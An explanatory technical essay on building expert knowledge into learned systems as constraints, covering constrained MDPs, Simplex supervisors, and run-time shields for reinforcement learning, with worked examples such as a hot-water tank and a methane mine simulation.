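# Expert knowledge as constraints on learned systems: shields, physical laws, constrained decoding and rule-based guards

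## What it means to constrain a learned system with expert knowledge

An expert constraint is a limit that people place on a learned system's actions or outputs, based on their knowledge of a field. A pharmacist's maximum dose, an electrical engineer's voltage band and the law of conservation of energy can all serve as constraints. They matter most where training data are scarce and a single bad decision does lasting harm, because the examples or trials a system learns from may not include the case a specialist has in mind. Engineers constrain many kinds of learned systems. The simplest to describe are those that use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results.

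### A policy, a reward and a limit on cost

Suppose a program runs the heating in a house. Once an hour it reads the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and whether anyone is home, then switches the boiler on or off. The readings make up the state, s, and the switching is the action, a. The house then warms or cools, partly by chance, since somebody may open a window. After each step the program receives a reward, r, of one point if the people at home are comfortable, minus the price of the gas. The program learns a rule for choosing an action in each state, called its policy, π.

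Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. It consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

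R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Nothing in that formula protects the water pipes. If the family is away in January, the best-scoring policy lets the house freeze. One remedy is to give freezing a number of its own, a cost c that equals 1 for every hour in which the pipes are below zero and 0 otherwise. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to the mathematician Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

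maximise R(π) subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here d is the expert's limit on expected cost. Many training methods handle it by training the policy on r − λc, where λ is the weight on each unit of cost. They raise λ while the expected cost is above d and lower it when the expected cost is below d. At the end of training, λ is the amount of reward the policy gives up to avoid one more unit of cost. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that fixing λ in advance does not guarantee that the policy stays within the limit.

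The E in the formula means that the limit applies to an average. If d allows one freezing hour per winter and we ignore discounting, a policy that keeps the pipes warm for nineteen winters and lets them freeze for twenty hours in the twentieth meets the limit exactly. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) calls this kind of limit soft because individual runs can violate the condition while the average satisfies it. With several cost limits, the best policy may have to choose between actions at random to meet the permitted averages, which would be strange in a system that prescribes drugs.

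There are two ways to tighten the formula. The first is to set d to zero. If costs are never negative, only a policy that never enters unsafe states has an expected cost of zero, so the limit on the average becomes an absolute ban. *SB-TRPO* (2025) does this and notes that most earlier work allowed a positive limit. It also assumes that training happens in a simulator or some other place where violations do no damage, because the policy has to learn the ban by breaking it. The second way is to require c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step. Maximum doses, pressure limits in chemical plants and voltage limits on a power grid all have this form. Learning alone is bad at enforcing such limits, so designers often use a separate mechanism outside the policy.

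A hard constraint is a limit the system cannot break as long as the constraint's assumptions hold. A soft constraint is added to training as a penalty, and the trained system may still break it. Usage varies, and Kushwaha and colleagues in places call expected-cost limits hard, in contrast to a fixed penalty, but the owner of the house cares whether the pipes can burst on a particular night.

### Where the knowledge goes in

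von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, surveyed the ways in which researchers combine prior knowledge with data, and sorted them by the stage at which the knowledge enters: the training data, the form of the model, the learning algorithm or the finished output. For constraints a slightly different division is handier, into the training objective, the model's structure, the output step and a check at run time.

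A model normally trains by minimising its error on labelled examples. Designers can add expert knowledge to this objective as a second term, which measures how far the predictions break a known relation and is multiplied by a weight. Von Rueden and colleagues give the example of a cancer surgeon who knows from experience that the number of affected lymph nodes rises with tumour size. Training can express this as an inequality and penalise every prediction that contradicts it. The added term needs no labels, which helps when labelled cases are scarce. But the constraint is soft, because the penalty applies only during training. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) note in *HardNet++* that such penalties do not guarantee that the model satisfies the constraint in use. Supplying the knowledge through simulated training examples does not guarantee it either.

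Building the knowledge into the model's structure can work better. *Pinet* (2025) describes a network whose last layer moves the earlier layers' output to the nearest point in the permitted set. This makes the constraint a hard limit that every output satisfies, whatever the network has learned. However, the expert can only impose constraints whose permitted sets have a convenient convex shape. Goertzen and colleagues extend the idea to curved constraints by moving the output towards the permitted set in repeated small corrections. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the remaining violation can be made arbitrarily small.

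Building rules into a network's structure does not guarantee that the trained network will follow them. In the knowledge-based neural networks of the 1990s, engineers translated if-then rules into neurons and connection weights, then trained the network on data. Training could change those weights, so the rules were only a starting point and the network could learn to depart from them.

At the output step, the designer leaves the model unchanged and restricts its output. A program can discard any prediction that conflicts with a known constraint. Language models produce text one small piece at a time, and constrained decoding removes the continuations that a rule forbids before the model picks the next piece. Discarding a prediction makes the constraint a hard limit. Von Rueden and colleagues also list the option of only marking a prediction as suspicious, which leaves the decision to whoever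 reads the mark.

A run-time check, or guard, evaluates a proposed action in the situation where the system would take it. Some guards are plain lists of rules. Others are shields, which use a specification (an exact statement of what must always or never happen) and an environment model (a description of how the world responds to actions) to work out which actions to block. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, regard the resulting limit as provable, provided the environment model is correct.

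By the definition above, a constraint can be soft even if it acts at the moment of decision. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a run-time shield for simulated diabetes care that adds finite bonuses and penalties to the policy's preference for each action. The shield makes a dangerous dose much less likely, but not impossible.

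### From expert systems to supervised controllers

Programs built on specialists' knowledge predate most machine learning. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define an expert system as a program that applies substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems. An early example is PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease that Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that all of PUFF's diagnostic knowledge was contained in 55 if-then rules. One rule concludes, with a strength of 0.9, that a patient has emphysema if four conditions on airway obstruction, gas diffusion and lung volume are met.

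No textbook contained these rules, so engineers drew them out of one physiologist by working through a hundred chosen cases. The physiologist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by gaps and contradictions in the rule set, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from rules already in it. Feigenbaum said of the expert, "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." Much of what a specialist does is good guessing that the specialist cannot put into words, and it becomes apparent only when a concrete case goes wrong.

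Even so, the engineers needed less than 50 hours with the expert to get PUFF to agree with expert readings in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of comparisons on 150 new cases, depending on the disease and on how strict a match they required. This is good evidence that they had captured an expert's judgement, but not that the judgement was correct, because the standard of comparison was again an expert. By 1986, Bobrow and colleagues were trying to temper what they saw as unrealistic expectations of the whole field, and they proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

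Control engineers arrived at a more modest use of expert knowledge because factories would not install better software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a process improvement that worked in a pilot plant but never reached the real one, because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production completely. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote did not help, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, and upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the upgrade has a bug.

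In the Simplex architecture, a simple trusted controller supervises a complex one. The designers divide the states of the plant into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety specification rules out the mishap states. New and untested software runs the plant, but it communicates with the outside only through a trusted safety unit, which can cut it off and hold the plant in a safe condition. Phan (2019) extends the scheme to neural networks and has the simple controller take over when the complex one proposes an action that would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the simple controller could no longer guarantee safety.

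Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting method they have proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. They let the fast method rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, give it a time limit, and check that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow method sorts the list instead. The answer is always right and usually quick, whatever the fast method is, even if it is a human.

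Control systems often can't check that a command is correct, so Simplex checks whether the system could still recover from the state the command would produce. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a backup based on the older 747's control laws can stabilise. Another is the hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine, which has to be safe whatever the patient does because nobody can verify that the patient will use it correctly.

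In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues (1995) let audience members insert arbitrary bugs into software that was balancing an upright pendulum, and reported that control never became worse than with the trusted version. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the method to a semiconductor process in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) puts it around deep-learning components and isolates the learned software from the safety-critical software on the same chip.

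Simplex requires far less expert knowledge than PUFF did. PUFF's 55 rules had to cover the whole diagnosis, whereas a Simplex supervisor needs only the boundary of danger and a reliable way back from it. However, safety then depends on that boundary being correct. The 1995 design also assumes that the controllers can observe the true state of the plant, which is reasonable for a pendulum but much less so for a patient.

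### Alignment, and how a correct-looking rule goes wrong

Alignment here means behaviour that serves what the experts and the people affected intend. A system can obey a written rule without serving that intent, or break the rule and still serve it. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to wait three hours between insulin doses, to prevent a dangerous fall in blood glucose. If the patient eats a large second meal after two hours, a program that enforces the wait obeys the doctor's words but leaves glucose high for the rest of the afternoon, which neither of them wanted. Kushwaha and colleagues treat alignment as a separate problem that complements safe reinforcement learning, the problem of whether the specified reward leads to the intended behaviour. The same question applies to a specified constraint.

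Written knowledge can fail in four ways, and it can also forbid too much. Insulin dosing supplies an example of each.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The written knowledge does not mention the situation or the harm | A rule caps each dose but takes no account of insulin still active from earlier ones |
| False rule | The rule is as its author intended, but wrong about the world | A dose limit assumes an average response to insulin; this patient responds twice as strongly |
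| Translation error | The formal rule differs from what the expert meant | The doctor means "no insulin if glucose is low or falling towards low"; the code tests only whether it is low now |
| Input error | A correct rule receives a wrong reading | The sensor shows 190 mg/dL when the true value is 80, so the rule permits a dose |
| Over-blocking | The rule forbids an action that would have been safe or better | The three-hour wait blocks insulin for a second meal |

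Kwon and colleagues found that fixed rules often miss the delayed danger of overlapping insulin doses. They found too that policies which kept within their limits on the simulated patients used for training frequently violated them on new patients, whose bodies handled insulin differently. A rule can also be false because the medical profession was wrong, as when later trials overturn an accepted clinical recommendation.

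Fixing one of these faults can create another. When Kwon and colleagues ran their shield at glucose levels between 60 and 80 mg/dL, small amounts of noise made it repeatedly recommend unnecessary sugar. They fixed this by switching off the predictive check in that range and relying on the policy. The clinical threshold for low glucose is 70 mg/dL, so the fix also removed the check for some patients whose glucose was already low.

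One view is that expert constraints improve alignment, because a specialist can state in a sentence what a learner would otherwise discover only by doing harm, and because a hard limit holds however badly the policy has learned. Another view is that constraints mainly move the failure into the encoded knowledge, where it may be harder to notice because the system now comes with a guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues favour shields but concede the premise of this objection: a shield does not protect against a state that its model wrongly treats as harmless, and it cannot make a camera recognise an object.

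Deciding between the two views requires comparing outcomes that the rule does not itself define, such as hours of low blood glucose in real or realistically simulated patients, with and without the constraint. Counting broken rules is not enough, because a hard constraint reduces that count to zero on either view. If the violations disappear but the harm remains, the failure has moved to something the rule does not cover.

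## Shields: blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield checks what could follow from an action. For example, it has to slow a car heading for a cliff while the road just ahead is still clear, because braking at the edge is useless. A plain list of rules checks only the current situation, which is why fixed insulin rules miss the delayed danger of overlapping doses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield for a reinforcement-learning system from a specification and a rough environment model.

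### From a sentence to a game

The specification has to be exact enough for a program to check. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G p ("always p") means p holds at every step from now on. X p ("next p") means p holds one step later. F p ("eventually p") means p holds now or at some later step.

Shields handle safety properties most easily. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a finite record of the system's behaviour is enough to prove a violation. For example, "the drone reaches its destination within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because if the drone hasn't arrived when the time runs out, the record proves the failure. Without the deadline, the requirement is no longer a safety property, because the drone may still arrive however long it has wandered.

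A program translates the safety property into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state according to what happens at each step. One state means that the system has broken the property. The others record history, such as how long ago somebody switched a valve. The environment model is a second automaton, which lists what could happen after each action. It can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment can do.

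The program combines the two automata into a game. At each turn the controller chooses an action, and the environment responds in any way the model permits. The controller loses if the system ever breaks the property. A controller that can win against the worst permitted responses is also safe when the responses are not chosen to make it fail, as with the weather.

The algorithm solves this game backwards, starting by marking the unsafe states. It then marks every state in which each of the controller's actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, and a controller that starts there can stay there forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

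### A tank worked by hand

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank, and a smaller tank is easy to solve on paper. Its level must stay between 1 and 9 litres. An open valve adds 2 litres at each step, and the people in the house draw off 0 or 1 litre. To limit wear, a valve that has just switched must keep its new position for three steps, counting the step in which it switches. The specification has three parts:

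G(1 ≤ level ≤ 9)

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The middle line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The last line is the same rule for opening.

A state of the game consists of the water level, the valve's position and the number of further steps (0, 1 or 2) that the valve must hold that position. Nine levels are permitted, so there are 54 states within the limits. The level rises by 1 or 2 litres per step while the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 while it is closed.

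In the first round, the algorithm finds the states from which the tank could leave its limits at the next step, whatever the controller does. These are the states at 8 and 9 litres if the valve is open and has to stay open, and at 1 litre if it is closed and has to stay closed.

In round two, an open valve with two steps left to hold becomes dangerous at 6 and 7 litres, because the tank may reach 8 litres with one step still to go. A closed valve with two steps left becomes dangerous at 2 litres, because the level may fall to 1.

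Round three checks the states in which the controller can switch the valve. Opening the valve at 4 litres may bring the tank to 6 litres with two steps left to hold, which is dangerous. The state at 4 litres is still safe, because the controller can keep the valve closed. Closing the valve at 3 litres may likewise lead to danger, at 2 litres with two steps left, but the controller can leave the valve open. The round adds no new dangerous states, so the search stops with 45 of the 54 states in the winning region.

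Opening is therefore safe only at 3 litres or less, and closing only at 4 litres or more. Simple arithmetic confirms both figures. Three steps with the valve open add at most 6 litres, and 3 + 6 = 9. Three steps with it closed remove at most 3 litres, and 4 − 3 = 1. When the valve is free to switch, the shield permits the following:

| Level | Valve is closed | Valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | Must open | Must stay open |
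| 2–3 litres | May open or stay closed | Must stay open |
| 4–7 litres | Must stay closed | May close or stay open |
| 8–9 litres | Must stay closed | Must close |

The policy learns only in the two cells that offer a choice. There it can learn something the engineer does not know, such as how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

The algorithm derived the rule "do not open the valve above 3 litres" from limits and flow rates that any plumber could supply. This is an advantage over hand-written rules, because an engineer who had written only "close the valve at 8 litres" would have risked an overflow whenever the tank reached 8 litres while the valve still had to stay open. In the 100-litre version, the game has 602 states and the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The program computed this shield in less than a second.

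Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out. This minimum depends on the model, so a vaguer model leads to more unnecessary blocking. If the engineer knew only that the house draws between 0 and 2 litres per step, the shield would forbid closing the valve when the water level is below 7 litres, even if the house never drew more than 1 litre per step.

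### Before the policy or after it

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of the safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the policy, but it works only with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns, but its designer has to decide what will replace an unsafe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several options: a fixed action such as braking, the available action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the policy rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues have the policy submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe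 one.

Replacing actions makes it harder to assign credit during training. Suppose the tank holds 5 litres, the policy proposes to open the valve, and the shield keeps it closed. The step earns a reward. If the learning algorithm credits the reward to "open", the policy learns to favour an action that the system did not carry out. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield chose. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat the rejected proposal. The algorithm can penalise the proposal so that the policy learns to avoid it, or give it the same reward as the replacement and let the policy keep proposing it. In their test on a grid with a moving opponent, the only learner to find the best route submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalties.

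With either answer the shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when it does not. They trained programs to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, some with no shield, some with a shield that merely blocked risky moves, and some with a shield that also sent a penalty for every blocked move. They then ran the finished policies with and without a shield. The results for an aggressive player, which earned points by cutting off its opponent, were as follows:

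| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The four policies performed about equally well with the shield on, but those trained behind a shield were clearly worse without it, and the penalties made up only part of the difference. The unshielded learner had crashed often enough to learn how bad a crash is. Measuring safety only with the shield on therefore hides how much a policy depends on it. If the shield fails, a policy trained behind it may be more dangerous than one that never had a shield.

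### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to converge on the best policy in any Markov decision process, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues show that this guarantee still holds when a shield is added, because the shield and the environment together form a larger Markov decision process from the learner's perspective.

The argument depends on conditions that a designer can easily break. The shield must not change during training, and it must choose any replacement action by a fixed rule or at random with fixed probabilities. The learner must also receive the shield's internal state, along with the environment's. In the tank, the shield's state is the number of steps for which the valve must still hold its position. Without that number, the same proposed action at the same water level would sometimes take effect and sometimes not, for no reason the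 learner could detect, so the process would no longer be Markov. The learner can do without the shield's state if the property restricts only the present situation, as "never touch a wall" does, and if the present situation also determines the state of the environment model.

Learning converges on the best policy the shield permits. If the shield blocks too much, learning still converges just as reliably, but on a worse policy.

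### Allowing a little risk

Absolute guarantees are sometimes out of reach. A drone cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft may do anything at all, and if the model lets every sensor fail at every moment, no action is safe. Könighofer and colleagues therefore describe probabilistic shields, which use the chances of each outcome. The designer chooses a horizon of h steps and a risk limit ε. The shield permits an action if the least achievable risk after it, within h steps, is at most ε:

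risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1) ≤ ε

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The term m(s′, h − 1) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within the remaining h − 1 steps if the controller always takes the safest action. It equals 1 if s′ is already unsafe. A program computes m for zero steps, then for one step, and so on up to h.

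In the tank example, suppose the house draws a litre with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of the other steps, and otherwise draws nothing. Opening the valve at 4 litres makes the tank overflow only if the house draws nothing for three steps in a row, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. At 5 litres, the tank overflows if the house draws water in at most one of the three steps, which has probability 0.028. At 6 litres, the probability of overflow is 0.271. A limit of ε = 0 gives the old rule of 3 litres, and ε = 0.03 lets the policy open the valve at up to 5 litres.

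The horizon matters because an event with a tiny chance at every step is almost certain to happen eventually. Over an unlimited future, the shield would be nearly as strict as one that permits no risk, so designers set the horizon to the length of the mission or the life of the battery. If no action meets the limit, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits only the least risky ones. Because ε applies to each decision separately, risks can add up over a series of permitted actions.

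An absolute shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. A probabilistic shield cannot always do both. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any overall risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can. Their proof needs only five states. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent and the system enters room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has one safe action and one that certainly causes harm. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room has a total risk of 50 per cent, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause harm. When the policy proposes the harmful action in room A, the correct decision depends on what it would have done in room B. The shield observes only what happened, so it must either block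 some acceptable policies or let through an unacceptable one.

One alternative that Heck and colleagues describe is an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in every situation it did not happen to reach. This shield never blocks a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations. It keeps every policy within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows no avoidable risk. They also build shields that start out strict and, after each episode, add choices from that episode that can be proved safe in combination. Updating after every step instead can let unsafe policies through.

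### The drone experiments

Könighofer and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of shield on a simulated drone that delivers packages on a small grid with buildings. In one task, a second drone shares the airspace, and the shield's model assumes that this drone is trying to collide with the first. The learner was rewarded for reaching the target and penalized for collisions and, slightly, for each step. Without a shield, it eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as with one, but it collided many times during training. With an absolute pre-shield, it never collided and learned in a fraction of the time, presumably because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task and the shield handled that.

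In the other task, wind has a 5 per cent chance at each step of pushing the drone off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with the risk limit ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer collisions. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with ε at 0.03 or 0.05 than with ε at 0 or no shield.

The drone's routes suggest why the zero-risk shield lowered its final reward. Without a shield, the drone took the shortest path, close to the buildings. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. The zero-risk shield blocked the gap altogether, so the drone had to take the long way round. This is a mild form of over-blocking, because the shield correctly enforced a limit that was stricter than the task needed.

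The experiment used one small map, so it does not show that some risk is better in general. Whether a 3 per cent risk of a crash is acceptable depends on what the drone might hit. The finding that shields speed up learning has more support. Alshiekh and colleagues saw it in grid worlds, a driving simulation and the water tank, but not in the submarine game *Seaquest*, where the shield enforced its rules without changing the score. Pranger and Könighofer also report faster learning in two new grid worlds. In one, a learner without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into lava throughout training. In the other, it never learned to escape a patrolling opponent. All these tests took place in simulations where the designers could write down the safety-relevant rules, which is the most favourable case for a shield.

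### Continuous, hidden and crowded environments

To build a shield for a machine that moves continuously, designers can divide its positions, speeds and angles into small cells and model every cell it might enter next. The safety guarantee still holds because the model leaves out no possible next cell. With a coarse grid, the shield blocks some safe actions, but a finer grid takes longer to compute.

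Sensors do not reveal the whole state either. One solution is to permit an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the readings. Suppose the gauge on the small tank may be wrong by 1 litre. The shield can then allow opening at readings of 2 or less and closing at 5 or more, and the controller always has a safe choice. If the gauge may be wrong by 2 litres, the controller has no safe choice when the valve is closed and the reading is 2, because the true level may be 4, too high to open the valve, or 1, too low to keep it closed. A shield could do better by remembering earlier readings, but Könighofer and colleagues note that finding policies for partly observed systems is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Most verification problems are also undecidable when several agents act on separate information, although researchers have built central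 and distributed shields for such groups.

Sometimes the safety specification changes at run time, as when a robot exploring a building discovers new obstacles it must avoid. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide the area around the robot into cells, any of which may hold an obstacle. With 400 cells there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, too many to prepare for one at a time, so they compute one shield per cell in advance, as if that cell held the only obstacle. When the robot detects several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. This can leave dead ends, where avoiding one obstacle forces the robot into another, so a backward search removes them. The program treats everything beyond sensor range as an obstacle. If the new shield has no safe action for the robot's current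 position, the old shield stays in force.

Corsi and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe among stationary obstacles. Preparing the shields took between about 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the fineness of the grid. Adapting them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. That is still slow for a robot whose simulated time step was a tenth of a second. The robot also got stuck at times, which didn't violate the safety rule because the rule only required it to avoid collisions.

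Getting the robot to move again requires an "eventually" property. No single step violates such a property, so there is no clear point at which a shield must intervene, and intervening early may override a policy that would have reached the goal unaided. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that intervenes gradually. Each time the policy misses a chance to make progress, the shield raises the probability of the actions that would make progress at the next such chance. It resets its count of missed chances once the policy takes one. A setting called γ controls how quickly the probability rises, so an operator can increase γ when a robot's battery runs low. Operators can also add goals while the robot is working. Under certain conditions on the environment, a small enough γ keeps the shielded policy's reward as close as desired to that of the original.

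### Limits of scale

The backward search is fast, with a running time proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows quickly because each extra variable multiplies the number of states. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states. Designers keep the model small by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that, with such reductions, shields can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

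Another remedy is to compute the shield only for situations that arise. In the Snake experiments, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues calculated the risk of each turn while the snake was moving towards the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. An earlier team had needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a comparable game, looking only 10 steps ahead. But the time for each calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the calculation is not guaranteed to finish before the snake reaches the crossing. The method therefore suits systems that can safely wait, such as a service robot in a corridor, better than a car on a motorway.

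A lack of tools is another obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer know of only one program, their own Tempest, that computes shields for probabilistic environments, and they say that reinforcement-learning researchers have seldom used shields because they required expertise in formal methods. Their new version connects Tempest to standard training software, but it still lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. Someone also has to write the environment model. Recent methods try to relax this requirement. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for uncertain probabilities, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model during training. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk.

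## When the shield's model of the world is wrong

A shield guarantees that the system never breaks the specification, provided the environment behaves as the shield's model assumes. If an assumption is false, the guarantee no longer applies, but the shield keeps running and looks no different.

In the small hot-water tank example, the shield lets the valve close at 4 litres because its model assumes that the house draws at most 1 litre per step during the three steps for which the valve must stay closed. If the house instead draws 2 litres in each of the first two steps, the level falls to zero, below the 1-litre minimum. The shield worked as designed, but its assumption about the house was false. The stricter shield for draws of up to 2 litres would have kept the tank within its limits.

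A monitoring program could notice the mistake, since a drop of 2 litres in one step contradicts the model. But by then the tank holds 2 litres and the valve has to stay closed for two more steps. If the house draws another 2 litres, the controller must either let the tank run low or break the rule that protects the valve from wear. Könighofer and colleagues note that designers have to define a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking or landing. For the tank, the designer would have to decide which of the two rules matters less.

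### A mine with water and methane

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that rewrites its own specification when an assumption fails. They tested it on a standard exercise in control software, a mine in which water collects and a pump removes it. Running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. The specification has two guarantees, which the controller must keep, and two assumptions about the mine:

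Guarantee 1: G(high water → X pump on)

Guarantee 2: G(methane → X pump off)

Assumption 1: G(pump on for two steps in a row → X no high water)

Assumption 2: G(no high water ∨ no methane)

If high water and methane occur together, the guarantees require the pump to be both on and off at the next step. Assumption 2 rules out that combination, and Georgescu and colleagues say it is there for simplicity. Real specifications can contain such assumptions too. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that engineers may choose assumptions because they make the guarantees achievable, not because they describe the real environment.

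GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of temporal logic that keeps assumptions separate from guarantees. Because of the restriction, a program can derive a controller from a GR(1) specification in polynomial time, whereas the time for unrestricted temporal logic can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

In the simulated mine, water counts as high above 10 units, and the pump removes 6 units per step. Methane appears intermittently and lasts four steps on average. Electricity costs four times as much at some times as at others, so a policy can save money by pumping early, while power is cheap. The reward subtracts the cost of power, the cost of switching the pump and a penalty for high water, but has no penalty for running the pump when methane is present. The simulator kept methane and high water from occurring together during training,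 as assumption 2 states, but allowed it during testing.

When that happens, the self-repairing shield pauses the policy and works through four steps:

1. A monitoring program records the events that broke the assumption.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption until the recorded events fit it. In the mine, it can simply delete assumption 2.
3. Another program checks whether a controller could still keep every guarantee under the weaker assumptions. If so, it computes a new shield and the policy resumes.
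4. If not, the checking program produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program weakens the guarantees until the counter-strategy no longer causes a violation, and the check in step 3 runs again.

In the mine the check fails, and the repair changes guarantee 1 to

G((high water ∧ no methane) → X pump on)

The ban on pumping when methane is present stays unchanged. *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023) presents the method, which produced achievable specifications in almost all of the paper's benchmark cases. Georgescu and colleagues put the method inside a running shield.

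### Perfect compliance with the repaired rules

Each learner trained for 200,000 steps, and the experiment was repeated ten times. An episode counted as a success if the system never broke the repaired rules. The override rate is the share of decisions in which the shield replaced the policy's choice.

| Controller | Success in training | Success in use | Reward in use | Override rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
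| Learner, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 | – |
| Learner, static shield with both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Learner, self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Learner, soft constraint (CPO) | 100% | 1% | −780 | – |
| Learner, soft constraint (PPO-Lagrangian) | 100% | 1% | −691 | – |
| Fixed program, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 | – |
| Fixed program, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1018 | – |

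The static shield's fall from 100 per cent to zero overstates how often it failed, because a single violation makes the whole episode a failure. The system still spent about 99 per cent of its time in states where it could obey the rules. But the violations were dangerous. When water and methane coincided, the static shield had no permitted action, so it let the policy's choice through, and the policy ran the pump in methane. The reward did not discourage this, and the shield had always prevented it during training. In the Snake experiments, policies trained behind a shield were also worse without one.

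Soft constraints did not protect against this false assumption. The two soft-constraint learners, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, were trained to keep expected costs within a limit. They obeyed the rules perfectly in training but almost never in deployment, presumably because their training contained no example of the conflict.

The fixed program with the repaired rules complied just as well as the learner behind the self-repairing shield, but its reward was about 250 points lower because, without learning, it could not choose the best times to pump.

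The scoring favours the self-repairing shield, because success means obeying the rules that the repair produced. Under the original rules, no controller could have succeeded in an episode where water and methane coincided. The result also does not show that the mine was safe, because the repaired rule lets water rise for as long as methane is present, and a flooded mine can still count as a success. The published results do not include how long the water stayed high. The nearest measure is the reward, which penalises both high water and pumping. It was 93 points lower with the self-repairing shield than with no shield.

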